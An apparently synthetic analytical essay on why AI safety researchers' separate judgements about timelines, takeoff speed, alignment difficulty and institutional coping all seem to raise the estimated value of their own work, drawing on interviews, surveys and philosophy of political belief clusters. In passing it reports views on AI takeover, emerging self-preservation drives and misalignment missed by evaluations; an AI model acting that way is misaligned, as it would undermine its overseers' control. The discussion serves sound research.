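# When a group's separate judgements all raise the estimate of its own impact: insight or bias, with AI safety researchers as the case

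## How a group estimates its own impact, and why agreement among the parts is puzzling

AI safety researchers try to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including causing human extinction. They disagree about how large the danger is, and so about how much their work matters. Some of them share a recognisable set of opinions: that AI will soon reach human level, that it will then jump far beyond it, that it is very hard to make such a system reliably do what its developers intend, that the companies and governments in charge will cope badly, and that their own kind of research can help. These opinions answer five different questions, from the rate of technical progress to the habits of institutions, yet all five seem to make the group's work more important.

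By others' accounts, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, comes close to fitting this description. In 2019 AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, interviewed five researchers who were relatively optimistic about AI safety. Bergal (2020), one of the interviewers, reported in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* that all five seemed to expect gradual progress, and that several also expected developers to fix problems as they found them. She had the impression that MIRI's researchers held the opposite view on both points. She also remarked that such questions might suit economists or sociologists better than safety researchers. How fast a technology improves and how conscientious its engineers are seem like separate subjects, so it is odd that opinions on them should be correlated.

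If a group weighed each question on its merits, its answers would probably imply a larger impact for the group than informed outsiders' answers do on some questions, and a smaller impact on others. If its answers imply a larger impact every time, the group may have understood something that outsiders have missed, or it may have made one mistake that affects all its answers. The same doubt can arise about a charity, a medical speciality or a political movement.

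### The estimate as a product

Safety work makes a difference only if the danger is real, nobody else removes it, and the work succeeds. An estimate of impact therefore multiplies several judgements together. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, one of the 2019 interviews, contains a short worked instance. Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, put the value of additional effort roughly as

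*share of the future's expected value lost through failed alignment × elasticity of that loss to effort ÷ total effort*

Alignment here means getting an AI to try to do what its developers want, and elasticity is the percentage by which the loss shrinks when effort grows by 1%. In Christiano's rough numbers, failed alignment makes the future 10% worse in expectation, though he said he had made up that figure. If enough people understood the problem thoroughly in advance, the loss might fall to 5%. One more person might contribute a thousandth of that five-point improvement, or about one part in 20,000 of the value of the whole future, which Christiano called a good deal.

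If a thousand people together achieve the whole five points, the average contribution is a thousandth of that, and Christiano had an effort of about that size in mind. Someone choosing a career needs the marginal contribution, which is the difference one more person makes to the existing field. The two are equal only if each recruit adds as much as the one before. Suppose instead that every doubling of the workforce removes the same half a percentage point of risk. Ten doublings take the field from one person to about a thousand and remove the full five points, so the average is still one in 20,000. But the last doubling, from five hundred people to a thousand, spreads its half-point over five hundred recruits, or one in 100,000 each. That is a fifth of the average, even if everyone agrees about AI. Returns can also rise with size when only a large team can solve a problem, and then the marginal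 contribution exceeds the average.

Christiano's first factor, the size of the loss, combines several judgements. Separating them gives a longer product, in which each judgement is an *impact variable*. The percentages below are invented, and each assumes that the conditions in the rows above it hold.

| Impact variable | Informed outsider | Member of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: human-level AI arrives while today's safety work is still relevant | 25% | 50% |
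| Takeoff speed: it goes far beyond human level too suddenly for anyone to fix problems as they appear | 25% | 50% |
| Alignment difficulty: the ordinary methods of the day fail | 20% | 40% |
| Others' coping: companies and governments do not prevent disaster some other way | 40% | 80% |
| The group's own work: it averts a disaster that would otherwise happen | 2% | 4% |
| Product | 1 in 10,000 | 32 in 10,000 |

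The group and the outsider differ by only a factor of two in each row. Reasonable people often differ by that much, and the evidence could hardly settle most of these questions. But because all five differences raise the group's estimate, together they make it 32 times the outsider's. If the group had been twice as high as the outsider on three variables and half as high on two, its estimate would have been only twice the outsider's.

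If the five questions were unrelated, and the group were as likely to give a lower figure than the outsider as a higher one on each, it would give a higher figure on all five about one time in 32. That probability is a different quantity from the 32-fold estimate, though both come from multiplying five twos. The same arithmetic applies to a sceptic who halves the outsider's figure in every row, whose estimate is a thirty-second of the outsider's and who has just as many convenient agreements to explain.

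### Pessimism and impact

The group's impact depends on how much its work can reduce *p(doom)*, the common shorthand for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Pessimistic answers raise a person's *p(doom)*, but they don't necessarily raise the estimate of how much the group can reduce it.

Estimates from Adam Gleave, then a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, illustrate the difference. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, he gave about a 10% chance that the alignment problem was so hard that there was probably nothing anyone could do, and a 20–30% chance that ordinary research would solve it by default. That left 60–70% for the cases in between, where safety work might change the outcome, and only those cases count towards impact. A hypothetical gloomier colleague who gave 60% to the hopeless case and 5% to the easy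 one would have a far higher p(doom) than Gleave but only 35% in between, and so, other things equal, would estimate about half as much impact.

The same thing happens when several pessimistic answers combine. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes worlds with short timelines, a sudden takeoff and no "alignment by default" (AI that turns out aligned without special effort) as "pretty doomed". It recommends spreading one's bets across other possible worlds too. Someone certain of all three conditions would have reason to think that safety work is badly needed but has almost no chance of helping.

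Most of the variables therefore pull both ways.

| Impact variable | Pessimistic answer | Why it can raise impact | Why it can lower impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | AI comes soon | The work is urgent and few people share it | Slow research does not finish in time |
| Takeoff speed | Sudden | Others get no warning, so the group does most of the research | Researchers have no weaker systems to learn from |
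| Alignment difficulty | Hard | Ordinary methods fail | Dedicated work is likelier to fail too |
| Others' coping | Bad | More remains for the group to do | Others may ignore what the group finds |
| The group's own work | It does not help | It cannot | The product falls towards zero |

On most accounts, short timelines increase the danger. Christiano put the loss from failed alignment above 10% if AI came soon, and Gleave told AI Impacts that evidence of longer timelines would reassure him, because people would have more time to diagnose problems. Short timelines also reduce the total effort spent on safety, and because Christiano's formula divides by that total, this raises the estimate of impact. Gleave described a feeling among AI researchers that hundreds of times more people would work on safety nearer the time, which would make the work of someone who starts decades early a tiny part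 of the total, though it may lay foundations for the rest. But short timelines also leave less time to finish the work, and a research programme that needs fifteen years achieves nothing if AI arrives in five. So the same opinion about timelines can raise the estimate for a group that does quick practical work and lower it for a group that does slow theoretical work.

Takeoff speed changes who does the research. According to *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, the risk never looks much more obvious in a fast takeoff than it does already, so people motivated by existential risk (the risk of losing humanity's whole future) do most of the alignment research. In a slow takeoff, many of the same problems show up earlier in ordinary systems, where other engineers will encounter them. Some researchers also think the danger itself depends heavily on takeoff speed. Rohin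 Shah, another doctoral student at the Berkeley centre, put the chance of catastrophe without extra safety work at around 10%. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he raised this to perhaps 70% for a world in which AI goes from below human level to far above it within a week, though he said he endorsed that figure even less than his others.

That is a sevenfold rise in danger, but safety work does not necessarily become seven times as valuable. Shah was optimistic mainly because he expected that, under gradual progress, AI systems would fail in small ways before they failed in fatal ones, and that people would learn from the small failures. In a sudden takeoff, nobody would get those lessons, including safety researchers. They would then do a larger share of the research but be less likely to get it right.

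Alignment difficulty has the most directly opposing effects on impact, because a harder problem makes dedicated work more necessary but less likely to succeed. As a crude model, let *d* be the chance that ordinary methods fail, and suppose that dedicated work then succeeds with chance 1 − *d*. Impact is proportional to *d*(1 − *d*), which is zero when *d* is 0% or 100% and greatest at 50%. Raising *d* from 20% to 40%, as the group in the example does, increases the product from 0.16 to 0.24, a 50% increase instead of a doubling. Raising it from 80% to 90% cuts the product from 0.16 to 0.09. To get a full doubling from this row and another from the row on its own work, the group has to believe that outsiders underestimate how hard the problem is for everyone else and overestimate how hard it is for the group.

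A low opinion of others can similarly lower the group's estimate of its impact as well as raise it, because AI companies would have to adopt whatever safety researchers discover. Gleave thought a few extra safety researchers were worth having largely because they might get the wider AI research community to pay more attention. Christiano told AI Impacts that people mostly do not want to build an AI that destroys everything, and that a clear enough argument would let them act on this. If developers instead patch over problems and carry on, safety researchers have more left to do, but the people best placed to use their work will ignore it.

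Unlike the other judgements, the judgement about the group's own work raises the estimate only if it is optimistic. Gleave summarised MIRI's outlook, in what he admitted might be a caricature, as the belief that any AI not designed from mathematical principles will be unsafe. That belief makes mathematical work indispensable. Shah thought that proving an AI system aligned was basically impossible, and someone who held both beliefs would think the work indispensable but out of reach. A person who is pessimistic by temperament would presumably be pessimistic about the group's work too, and would conclude that it hardly matters. Temperament therefore doesn't explain why people would combine pessimism about the world with considerable confidence in their own contribution to it.

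### Independent questions and independent people

How surprising the agreement is depends on whether the judgements are independent, which can mean either that the questions have no bearing on each other or that people's answers to them are uncorrelated. The philosopher Brian Hedden separates these two senses in *The Rational Partisan*, which discusses political opinion. Many Americans hold down-the-line liberal or conservative views, so someone's opinion on abortion is a fair guide to their opinions on gun control and the minimum wage. Opinions on different questions that the same people tend to hold together form a *cluster*. Hedden explains that this cluster is curious because the questions seem to be orthogonal, or independent in the first sense.

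*Direct evidence*, which Hedden calls first-order, bears on a question itself. *Higher-order evidence* concerns who believes what and how reliably they judge. Two questions are *orthogonal* if, on the direct evidence alone, an answer to one gives no reason for any answer to the other. If A is an answer to one question and B an answer to the other, learning that B is true doesn't change the probability of A: P(A | B) = P(A).

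Whether a used car has a sound gearbox and whether a house has a dry cellar are orthogonal questions. A test drive gives direct evidence about the car, a damp meter gives direct evidence about the cellar, and neither bears on the other question. But if the same man is selling both and vouches for both, his word, together with what the buyer knows of his honesty, is higher-order evidence that connects the two questions. A buyer who finds water in the cellar then has a new reason to worry about the gearbox. The definition excludes higher-order evidence because otherwise hardly any two questions on which the same people had opinions would count as orthogonal. The distinction between the two kinds of evidence is not perfectly clean, and Hedden himself has argued elsewhere, with Kevin Dorst, that almost all evidence is higher-order.

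Orthogonality also comes in degrees. In Hedden's example, a view on government-funded health care does not commit anyone to a view on government-funded schools, but the first does bear on the second. Some of the impact variables for AI seem to be partly related in this way. Shah expected others to cope partly because he expected a gradual takeoff. Christiano described several "saving throws", or separate chances for things to turn out well. According to AI Impacts, he added that these are correlated, since a society too incompetent to solve the alignment problem is also more likely to fail to coordinate on not building dangerous systems.

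Independence between people is different from independence between questions. Here, two people are independent on a question if whether one gets it right is no guide to whether the other does. Twenty researchers who learned their views from the same teacher are not independent, and their agreement is little more evidence than the teacher's opinion alone. This can happen even when the questions are orthogonal, since a student can copy five unrelated opinions as easily as one. Independent people can also be asked linked questions. If twenty strangers who have never spoken are each asked whether it will snow and whether the trains will run late, those who expect snow will probably also expect delays.

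One person's mistakes can be related even when the questions are orthogonal. The seller may be wrong about both the gearbox and the cellar because he wants the money. A *shared error* is a mistake with one cause that moves several judgements in the same direction. It can produce a cluster even when the direct evidence gives no reason for one.

### Four explanations

A group's separate judgements may all raise the estimate of its own impact because of bias, with a wish to matter, a shared mood or loyalty to colleagues tilting every answer. The members may instead have real insight, and agree because they have answered each question correctly and the correct answers happen to favour their work. They may share an underlying model, such as a deeper belief about what intelligence is, that affects their answers to all five questions. Shah, for instance, told AI Impacts that perhaps all his other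 disagreements with MIRI could be traced back to the few he had listed. Or there may be a selection effect, in which people reach many different combinations of answers, and mainly those whose answers make the work look worthwhile join the group.

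## How opinions cluster among AI safety researchers

Averages cannot show whether opinions cluster. Suppose that out of a hundred researchers, half expect AI soon and half think alignment is hard. These could be the same fifty people or two different groups of fifty, and the averages would be the same. A *correlation* measures how strongly the answers to the two questions go together, from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no tendency. If opinion splits evenly on both questions, a correlation of 0.3 means that about 65 researchers in a hundred give matching answers (soon and hard, or late and easy), compared with 50 if the answers were unrelated.

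Hardly anyone has published figures on how opinions cluster among AI safety researchers. Most of what people believe about the clusters comes from interviews and researchers' impressions of one another.

### The relative optimists and "viewpoint X"

The five relative optimists of the 2019 AI Impacts interviews were Christiano, Gleave, Shah, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the economist Robin Hanson. Christiano and Gleave shared Shah's expectation that people would fix problems as they came up. Gleave connected this with gradual progress, in which companies would have to solve narrow versions of the safety problem to make their products work, and broader versions as AI improved. Hanson said the case for starting early had rested on a scenario in which everything happens very fast and in one place. He did not rule that scenario out, but thought many people overestimated its probability.

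AI Impacts chose these people for their optimism, so the interviews show what some optimists had in common but not whether pessimists lacked it. Bergal's only account of the pessimists was her impression of MIRI, and her interviewees could add little to it. Shah said that MIRI apparently still believed in fast takeoff but that he had no clear picture of why. Christiano said that MIRI's researchers had strong intuitions about things being hard, which very few people in machine learning shared or even understood. The optimists were also not optimistic about everything. Gleave complained that AI research had become almost obsessed with flashy results at the expense of reliable engineering, and he did not expect it to solve all the safety problems as far ahead of time as he would like.

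Shah has separately described the outlook he disagreed with, from his experience of discussing alignment online. He called it "viewpoint X", because "the MIRI viewpoint" was not exactly right, and he listed five features that he tended to find together:

- a strong focus on extremely superintelligent systems
- a strong focus on utility functions, which are numerical rankings of outcomes that an agent tries to maximise
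- a demand that any idea connect, by a sequence of logical steps, to a full solution
- a preference for exact precision over robustness to errors
- a "security mindset", roughly the habit of looking for every way a system could fail

These are mostly habits of research, and none of them answers any of the five questions about impact, though some fit particular answers. Someone who thinks mainly about extremely superintelligent systems will probably worry less about the weaker systems that come before them, and someone who insists on precision presumably thinks that small mistakes can be fatal. But Shah was describing a way of thinking, and going from that to a set of predictions is an inference.

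Shah disagreed most with the list's emphasis on precision and on utility functions, and found the other three features reasonable in moderation. Another participant in the discussion said that many MIRI researchers seemed to have dropped the demand for a complete chain of steps, or had never made it, and Shah agreed that their writings reflected this. His evidence that viewpoint X dominated was informal. He looked through about twenty recent posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for this kind of research, and assigned all of them to viewpoint X except some newsletters and retrospectives. Because he was both the judge and the dissenter, the count is better evidence of how isolated he felt than of what the other writers believed.

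### The optimistic cluster

Observers associate an opposite set of opinions with people around Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and Mechanize, a company founded by former Epoch researchers. According to one sympathetic outsider, the main ideas include long timelines, a gradual takeoff that eventually leads to explosive economic growth, optimism about alignment, and concern about overregulation. The same outsider said Matthew Barnett had written the most about these ideas in public.

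Long timelines, a gradual takeoff and tractable alignment would all tend to reduce the estimated impact of safety work. Concern about overregulation goes a little further, since it implies that governments may do too much about AI, whereas pessimists expect them to do too little. This cluster is therefore nearly the opposite of the pessimistic one. But it also includes opinions with no obvious bearing on the impact of safety research, such as unease about hawkishness towards China and a belief that AI systems may be sentient and deserve rights. Impact alone therefore does not seem to explain why these opinions occur together.

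This description is loose. One member of the Epoch team, answering a critic, said they had moved towards shorter timelines some years earlier. Another reader objected that the ideas were not original to Epoch, and that the group had mostly taken a new package of positions on questions raised by MIRI and its circle. There are also more than two clusters. The same outsider distinguished two larger groups among people worried about AI risk. One, around MIRI and the campaigns to pause AI development, combines a high p(doom) with calls to stop. The other, around the research organisations Redwood Research and METR and the AI company Anthropic, focuses on practical safety techniques and working with the companies. Other people in the field immediately disputed this grouping, arguing that Anthropic as a whole thinks very differently from the other organisations. The number of clusters depends on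 how finely one divides them, and the outsider conceded that most people within each group disagree on many important questions.

### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

Two widely read publications from April 2025 set out the opposing outlooks. "AI 2027", a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, describes AI that automates AI research and then improves very rapidly. "AI as Normal Technology", by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, treats AI as comparable to electricity or the internet, with effects that spread through the economy over decades.

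The disagreement covers nearly all the impact variables. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects six of its opponents' theses. The first three are that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible. The other three are that people can keep AI in check by controlling it without aligning it, that society can give speculative risks low priority, and that it need not prepare for distant ones. On the optimistic side, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains why the argument is so hard to settle piece by piece. It has one section on how hard it is to find a middle ground, and another on how hard it is to understand one worldview while committed to another.

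The two sides nevertheless agreed on a good deal. In July 2025 some of them met for a two-day workshop to look for strongly held disagreements about the near term, and were surprised to find none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) then listed eleven points that both sides accept. They agree that alignment is unsolved for current systems. They expect AI systems to remain misaligned, often in ways that evaluations miss, and want people to treat every system as possibly misaligned. Both sides think that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. They also think that a secret, rapid improvement in AI capabilities would be dangerous.

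The remaining disputes are mostly about what happens later. Three "AI 2027" authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least the next fifty years, because they think building strong AGI would require slow feedback from the real world. They regard alignment as helpful but expect to rely heavily on other forms of control, whereas "AI 2027" predicts that these will fail as systems become superhuman.

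Some opinions are shared across clusters. Narayanan and Kapoor need not believe that alignment is going well to be relaxed about superintelligence. "AI 2027" predicts continuous progress, the belief that distinguished the optimists in 2019. It combines this with short timelines and alarm because it predicts that the continuous curve will become very steep once AI does the research. Shah had similarly stressed in his interview that a "slow" takeoff need not be slow in calendar time. Two researchers can therefore agree on whether progress will be gradual but expect quite different consequences for the people who would have to respond.

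A document by five or six people is weak evidence about a whole field. They also set out to find common ground, and much of what they agreed on concerns the next few years, when their forecasts differ least.

### What surveys have measured

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. About 10% replied. Of his 111 respondents, two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry, and only about ten were safety researchers, most of whom he reached through a fellowship programme in Cambridge.

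Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on the most common objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists. The table shows each statement's correlation with the opinion that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and the average ratings of two professional groups.

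| Statement | Correlation with "AGI is too far away" | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | −0.31 | 3.57 | 2.40 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 0.22 | 2.57 | 3.09 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks | 0.33 | 1.57 | 3.27 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 0.23 | 1.29 | 2.93 |
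| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | −0.29 | 3.71 | 3.35 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 0.30 | 2.14 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should worry about catastrophe | −0.24 | 4.71 | 3.95 |
| Some AIs may deserve moral concern | −0.01 | 4.29 | 3.29 |

Field concluded that the experts hold two worldviews. In the first, AI is a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own, people can switch it off, and the risks are overstated. In the second, AI is an uncontrollable agent that will try to preserve itself. He identified these worldviews from the stronger correlations between statements, so they are groups of opinions and not necessarily groups of people. The same correlations would appear if respondents were spread evenly along a range from one outlook to the other.

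Some of these correlations are unsurprising. Someone who thinks that existing methods cannot produce AGI has a good reason to think it far off, and someone who thinks it far off has a good reason to call the risk overstated. The correlation between views on when AGI will arrive and views on whether anyone could turn it off is more interesting, because the two questions have little to do with each other. But it is modest, at 0.23. If both were yes-or-no questions with evenly split answers, about 62 people in a hundred would give matching answers. The real connection may be stronger, because a single question on a five-point scale measures an opinion crudely, which tends to weaken correlations. Even so, a person's answer to one of these questions is a poor guide to their answer to another.

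The averages come closer to the pattern that puzzles outsiders, since the safety researchers gave a more worried answer than the academics on every question about danger. But each of the safety researchers' averages is a whole number of sevenths, so apparently only seven of them rated the statements. Seven people, largely from one fellowship, cannot establish what safety researchers think, let alone how their opinions correlate. The survey also left out two of the impact variables, takeoff speed and how well others will cope. Its "timelines" question was about when respondents would like AGI to be built, and the answers had almost no correlation (0.09) with the belief that AGI is far away.

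Field also asked respondents how well they knew some terms from the safety literature. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than people, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. He suggested that much scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research, but the same correlation would appear if people who already worry about AI are the ones who read about it. Field also randomly assigned each respondent one of four short articles to read, three of them warnings about technology, and found no clear change in opinion afterwards. That result gives the unfamiliarity explanation little support, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

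In February 2026, 59 people were polled before attending a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety. Their median probability that humanity would be extinct or permanently disempowered by 2100 was 25%, and their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. People with earlier dates tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25. If the two answers were unrelated, a correlation at least that far from zero would still occur in about one in eighteen groups of this size. Part of the correlation may also follow logically, since earlier AGI leaves more of the century in which something can go wrong.

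The same poll gives some evidence of how respondents valued their own kind of work. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards putting more resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. Those who expected it later leaned fairly strongly towards fewer, and respondents overall leaned slightly towards fewer. When they could choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth of fourteen. One would expect a higher share if everyone in the group simply favoured the field's traditional work, though many respondents worked on policy or other risks, and the question was about extra resources, not total importance. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a particular outlook. The organisers accepted that an event on existential risk selects for concern about it, but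 reported a wide range of opinion among attendees.

Other surveys have larger samples or more questions but don't report how the answers correlate. For *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop recruited about 125 alignment researchers in 2024, almost all through a post on the discussion site LessWrong. More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, and in general the researchers did not think alignment research was on track to succeed. The report focuses on the distribution of answers to each question, but Berg and colleagues released the anonymised data, so anyone could calculate the correlations between answers. They also found that personality and moral-values scores predicted many of the opinions better than chance. For instance, the best single predictor of support for a pause was how much a person valued liberty.

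Their most useful result for judging the clusters is that alignment researchers misjudged one another. Most did not expect AGI within five years but thought their colleagues did. They were also more hopeful about making significant progress on alignment before AGI than they believed the community to be. If researchers imagine their own field to be gloomier than it is, their impressions of a rival group may well be even less accurate. This is a reason to be careful with Bergal's impression of MIRI and Shah's viewpoint X, since nobody checked either by asking the people concerned.

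No survey seems to have asked a large group of safety researchers about all five impact variables and published the correlations between their answers. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* (2026) reports polls in which only 14 researchers rated 14 statements. With so few people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 before one can reasonably rule out chance. CaML presented the exercise as an initial probe and said it would love to see more accurate tracking of agreement and disagreement. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 people, but these were AI researchers in general.

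### Researchers whose opinions cross the clusters

Interviews can at least show how individuals combine their opinions. McLean (2024) interviewed seventeen AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, and wrote up the conversations for the research organisation FAR AI in *Big Picture AI Safety*. He found more opposition to the standard views than he had expected, and judged the field more divided on many important questions than an outsider might infer.

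Seven of the seventeen interviewees expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the day, with some additions, and four expected something quite different. Seven accepted to some degree the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, while two explicitly rejected it. Seven wanted regulation of AI development and two were unenthusiastic. Four thought a very rapid takeoff likely and one thought it unlikely. McLean did not raise every topic with everyone, so those not counted on a given question did not necessarily disagree.

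His choice of people affects these numbers in both directions. He looked for people with different opinions, which would make the field look more divided than it is. But nobody from MIRI was available, so the group that supposedly holds the most consistent set of pessimistic opinions is missing. Everyone he approached also took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously.

Several of the people he quotes are hard to place in either cluster. Alex Turner thought the usual arguments for expecting misaligned AI to take over were no longer convincing, because language models had turned out to be good at understanding what people mean. He could still imagine an AI taking over on a human's orders. He would also have preferred AI to progress more slowly, although he opposed the campaign for a pause. Nora Belrose fit the optimistic cluster in putting the chance of an AI takeover at around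 1% and favouring open-source AI. But she gave a chance of around 5% to a future in which AI makes extreme inequality permanent, perhaps a "fate worse than death" for the world.

Others worried about AI but doubted that existing methods could reach human level, the reverse of the tendency in Field's survey. Daniel Filan suspected that AGI would differ from language models about as much as they differ from AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. He still thought AGI was possible within ten years, and his best guess at a catastrophe was that AIs would run the world and confine people to something like a wildlife reserve. David Krueger put a 60–80% chance on human-level AI coming mainly from deep learning, the method behind current systems, which left a 20–40% chance that it would not. Yet he found it highly plausible that the world would go from orderly to having superhuman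 systems out of control in less than a month, and he had little faith in the world's ability to coordinate.

Gleave appears in both sets of interviews. In 2019 he was one of the relative optimists who expected gradual progress. A few years later he told McLean that an AI no more capable than himself could pose a serious risk to humanity if a thousand copies could be run cheaply, so his concern did not depend on a sudden jump to superintelligence. He was also unsure that enlarging existing models would reach human level, as the training data might run out. His view on the last impact variable, the value of the group's own work, lowers the estimate, because he thought it quite possible that the AI safety community had so far harmed the world.

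## The case that the pattern shows biased reasoning

People who suspect bias usually argue from the pattern itself, not from specific errors they have found in anyone's reasoning. They say that careful thought about each question separately would be very unlikely to produce this pattern, so something else probably did. Philosophers have developed this argument most fully for political opinion, where the clusters of views are much larger and better measured than among AI safety researchers.

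### Two opposed clusters

Americans who support gun control are much more likely than others to support welfare programmes and abortion rights. In *Why people are irrational about politics*, the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that if people formed political beliefs purely by weighing evidence, one would expect no correlation between their answers to logically unrelated questions such as these.

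Some correlations between opinions even run in the opposite direction from what we should expect. In Huemer's example, animals and fetuses seem to share most of the properties that matter morally, since both are sentient and neither is intelligent. Someone who believes that animals have rights therefore has a reason to think that fetuses do too, so opponents of abortion should tend to support animal rights. In fact they are less likely to. When two seemingly unrelated opinions go together, a connection that nobody has noticed may explain it, but here the obvious connection predicts the opposite correlation.

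Huemer concluded that probably neither the liberal nor the conservative cluster of political beliefs is the true one. He considered the possibility that beliefs cluster because some people are generally good at finding the truth, being intelligent or well informed. If affirmative action is just and abortion is permissible, such people will tend to believe both, and the two beliefs will be correlated although neither supports the other. But Huemer pointed out that this would produce only one cluster. People who are bad at finding the truth should make scattered mistakes, whereas in politics a great many people hold the opposite opinion on every issue. He thought it implausible that anyone is drawn towards falsehood in general.

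Hrishikesh Joshi developed the argument in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, using a survey in which Simon Cullen asked 406 online participants about nine issues: abortion, carbon taxes, illegal immigration, same-sex marriage, the minimum wage, gun control, affirmative action, policing and business regulation. Agreement that illegal immigration is a serious problem correlated at −0.385 with support for gun control, and support for a higher minimum wage correlated at 0.441 with the belief that the police target African Americans unfairly. For comparison, the correlation between the height and weight of male students is around 0.4. A single left–right dimension accounted for 44.2% of the variation in the answers.

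To show what is strange about this, Joshi imagines giving the public a hard multiple-choice physics quiz. The physicists' answers cluster around the correct ones, and everyone else's are scattered. If each question has two options, a layperson who guesses will get about half of them right. Laypeople are unreliable about physics, so physicists can ignore their disagreement. But if liberals are right about all nine political issues, conservatives who give the opposite answers are wrong about all nine. Joshi calls such people *anti-reliable*, meaning they do worse than chance. Someone who tossed a coin for each answer would have a 1 in 512 chance of getting all nine wrong.

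A single mistake can make someone anti-reliable about related questions. Joshi's example is an engineer who designs a moon lander believing that lunar gravity is 2.62 m/s² instead of 1.62, which makes all the calculations wrong. Similarly, a libertarian who is mistaken about the proper role of the state will be wrong about public spending on health care, unemployment insurance and housing. But it is much harder to think of one mistake that would give someone the wrong answer on questions as unrelated as abortion, guns and the minimum wage.

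Joshi considered several explanations for why one political side might be consistently wrong. Low intelligence would make a group's answers random rather than consistently wrong, and greater cognitive ability predicts both social liberalism and economic conservatism. Distrust of experts could make one side wrong on many subjects at once, but conservatives often agree with economists more than the left does. Some psychologists have found that conservatives pay more attention to threats. Joshi replied that the right amount of attention depends on how dangerous the world is, so this difference alone can't establish which side is mistaken. The same reply would apply to a finding that AI safety researchers are more alert to danger than other people.

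Joshi thought the most promising candidate was Jonathan Haidt's moral foundations theory. According to Haidt, liberals respond mainly to harm and unfairness, while conservatives also respond strongly to disloyalty, disrespect for authority and violations of sanctity. If these extra concerns distort moral judgement, they could make conservatives consistently wrong on the disputed issues but leave them right about much else. If they are good guides, liberals are wrong on those issues instead. Joshi was wary of Haidt's evidence, partly because the questionnaire counts agreement that chastity is an important virtue as concern for sanctity, so it may detect only conservative versions of that concern. But he accepted that some difference of this kind might eventually vindicate one side.

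Joshi concludes that people who confidently hold all the opinions of one cluster need to explain why the other side goes wrong so consistently. If they can't, they should become less confident and look for the evidence that the other side has seen. He compares them to a father who believes that his two-year-old is the cutest in the world. The father knows that parents commonly believe this, so he already has a reason for doubt, even if no one points it out.

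Someone who has read only one side's evidence may draw sensible conclusions from it. The bias is then in how the evidence reached them, so Joshi does not accuse partisans of being illogical. A researcher who learns about AI mostly from colleagues could be in the same position.

### What survives Hedden's objection

Hedden objects that a side can be wrong about every disputed question without being anti-reliable in general. Liberals and conservatives agree that the United States should not launch a nuclear strike on the United Kingdom, that slavery should be illegal, and that the government may require people to wear seatbelts. Hardly anyone thinks of these as political issues, because the two sides agree on them. A critic on the economics site Econlib made much the same point against Huemer in 2006, noting that nobody wants elected officials to be free to murder citizens. If two sides correctly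 agree on 91 out of 100 questions and one side is right about the remaining nine, the other side is still right about 91% of the questions.

Joshi sometimes limits his claim to the issues on which the parties disagree. Hedden thinks this narrower claim still fails, because the side that is wrong on those issues may be wrong by accident, without any tendency towards error.

Such an accident is possible, but a short calculation shows how much it requires. Suppose that two groups answer many orthogonal yes-or-no questions, that the first is right with probability *a* and the second with probability *b*, and that their mistakes are independent. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is the first group is

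*a*(1 − *b*) ÷ [*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*)]

If both groups are 90% accurate, the first group has a one in two chance of being right in any given disagreement, and a one in 512 chance of being right in all nine. If the first group is 95% accurate and the second is still 90% accurate, the first is right in 68% of disagreements, and its chance of being right in all nine is about 3%. If the first group is 99% accurate, that chance is 46%. So Hedden is right that the group that loses every disagreement need not be drawn towards falsehood, but the other group is unlikely to be right in all nine unless it hardly ever makes mistakes or the disagreements have a common cause.

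Hedden agrees that something has to explain why the mistakes cluster. He suggests, as a natural explanation, that the people making them are following an opinion leader. Huemer and Joshi could reply that the other cluster probably formed in the same way, so its members are no more likely to be right. Hedden denies that both clusters must have formed in the same way, and has a model in which one of them consists of independent thinkers who have found the truth. But until people know how their own cluster formed, they cannot count each member's judgement on each question as independent evidence.

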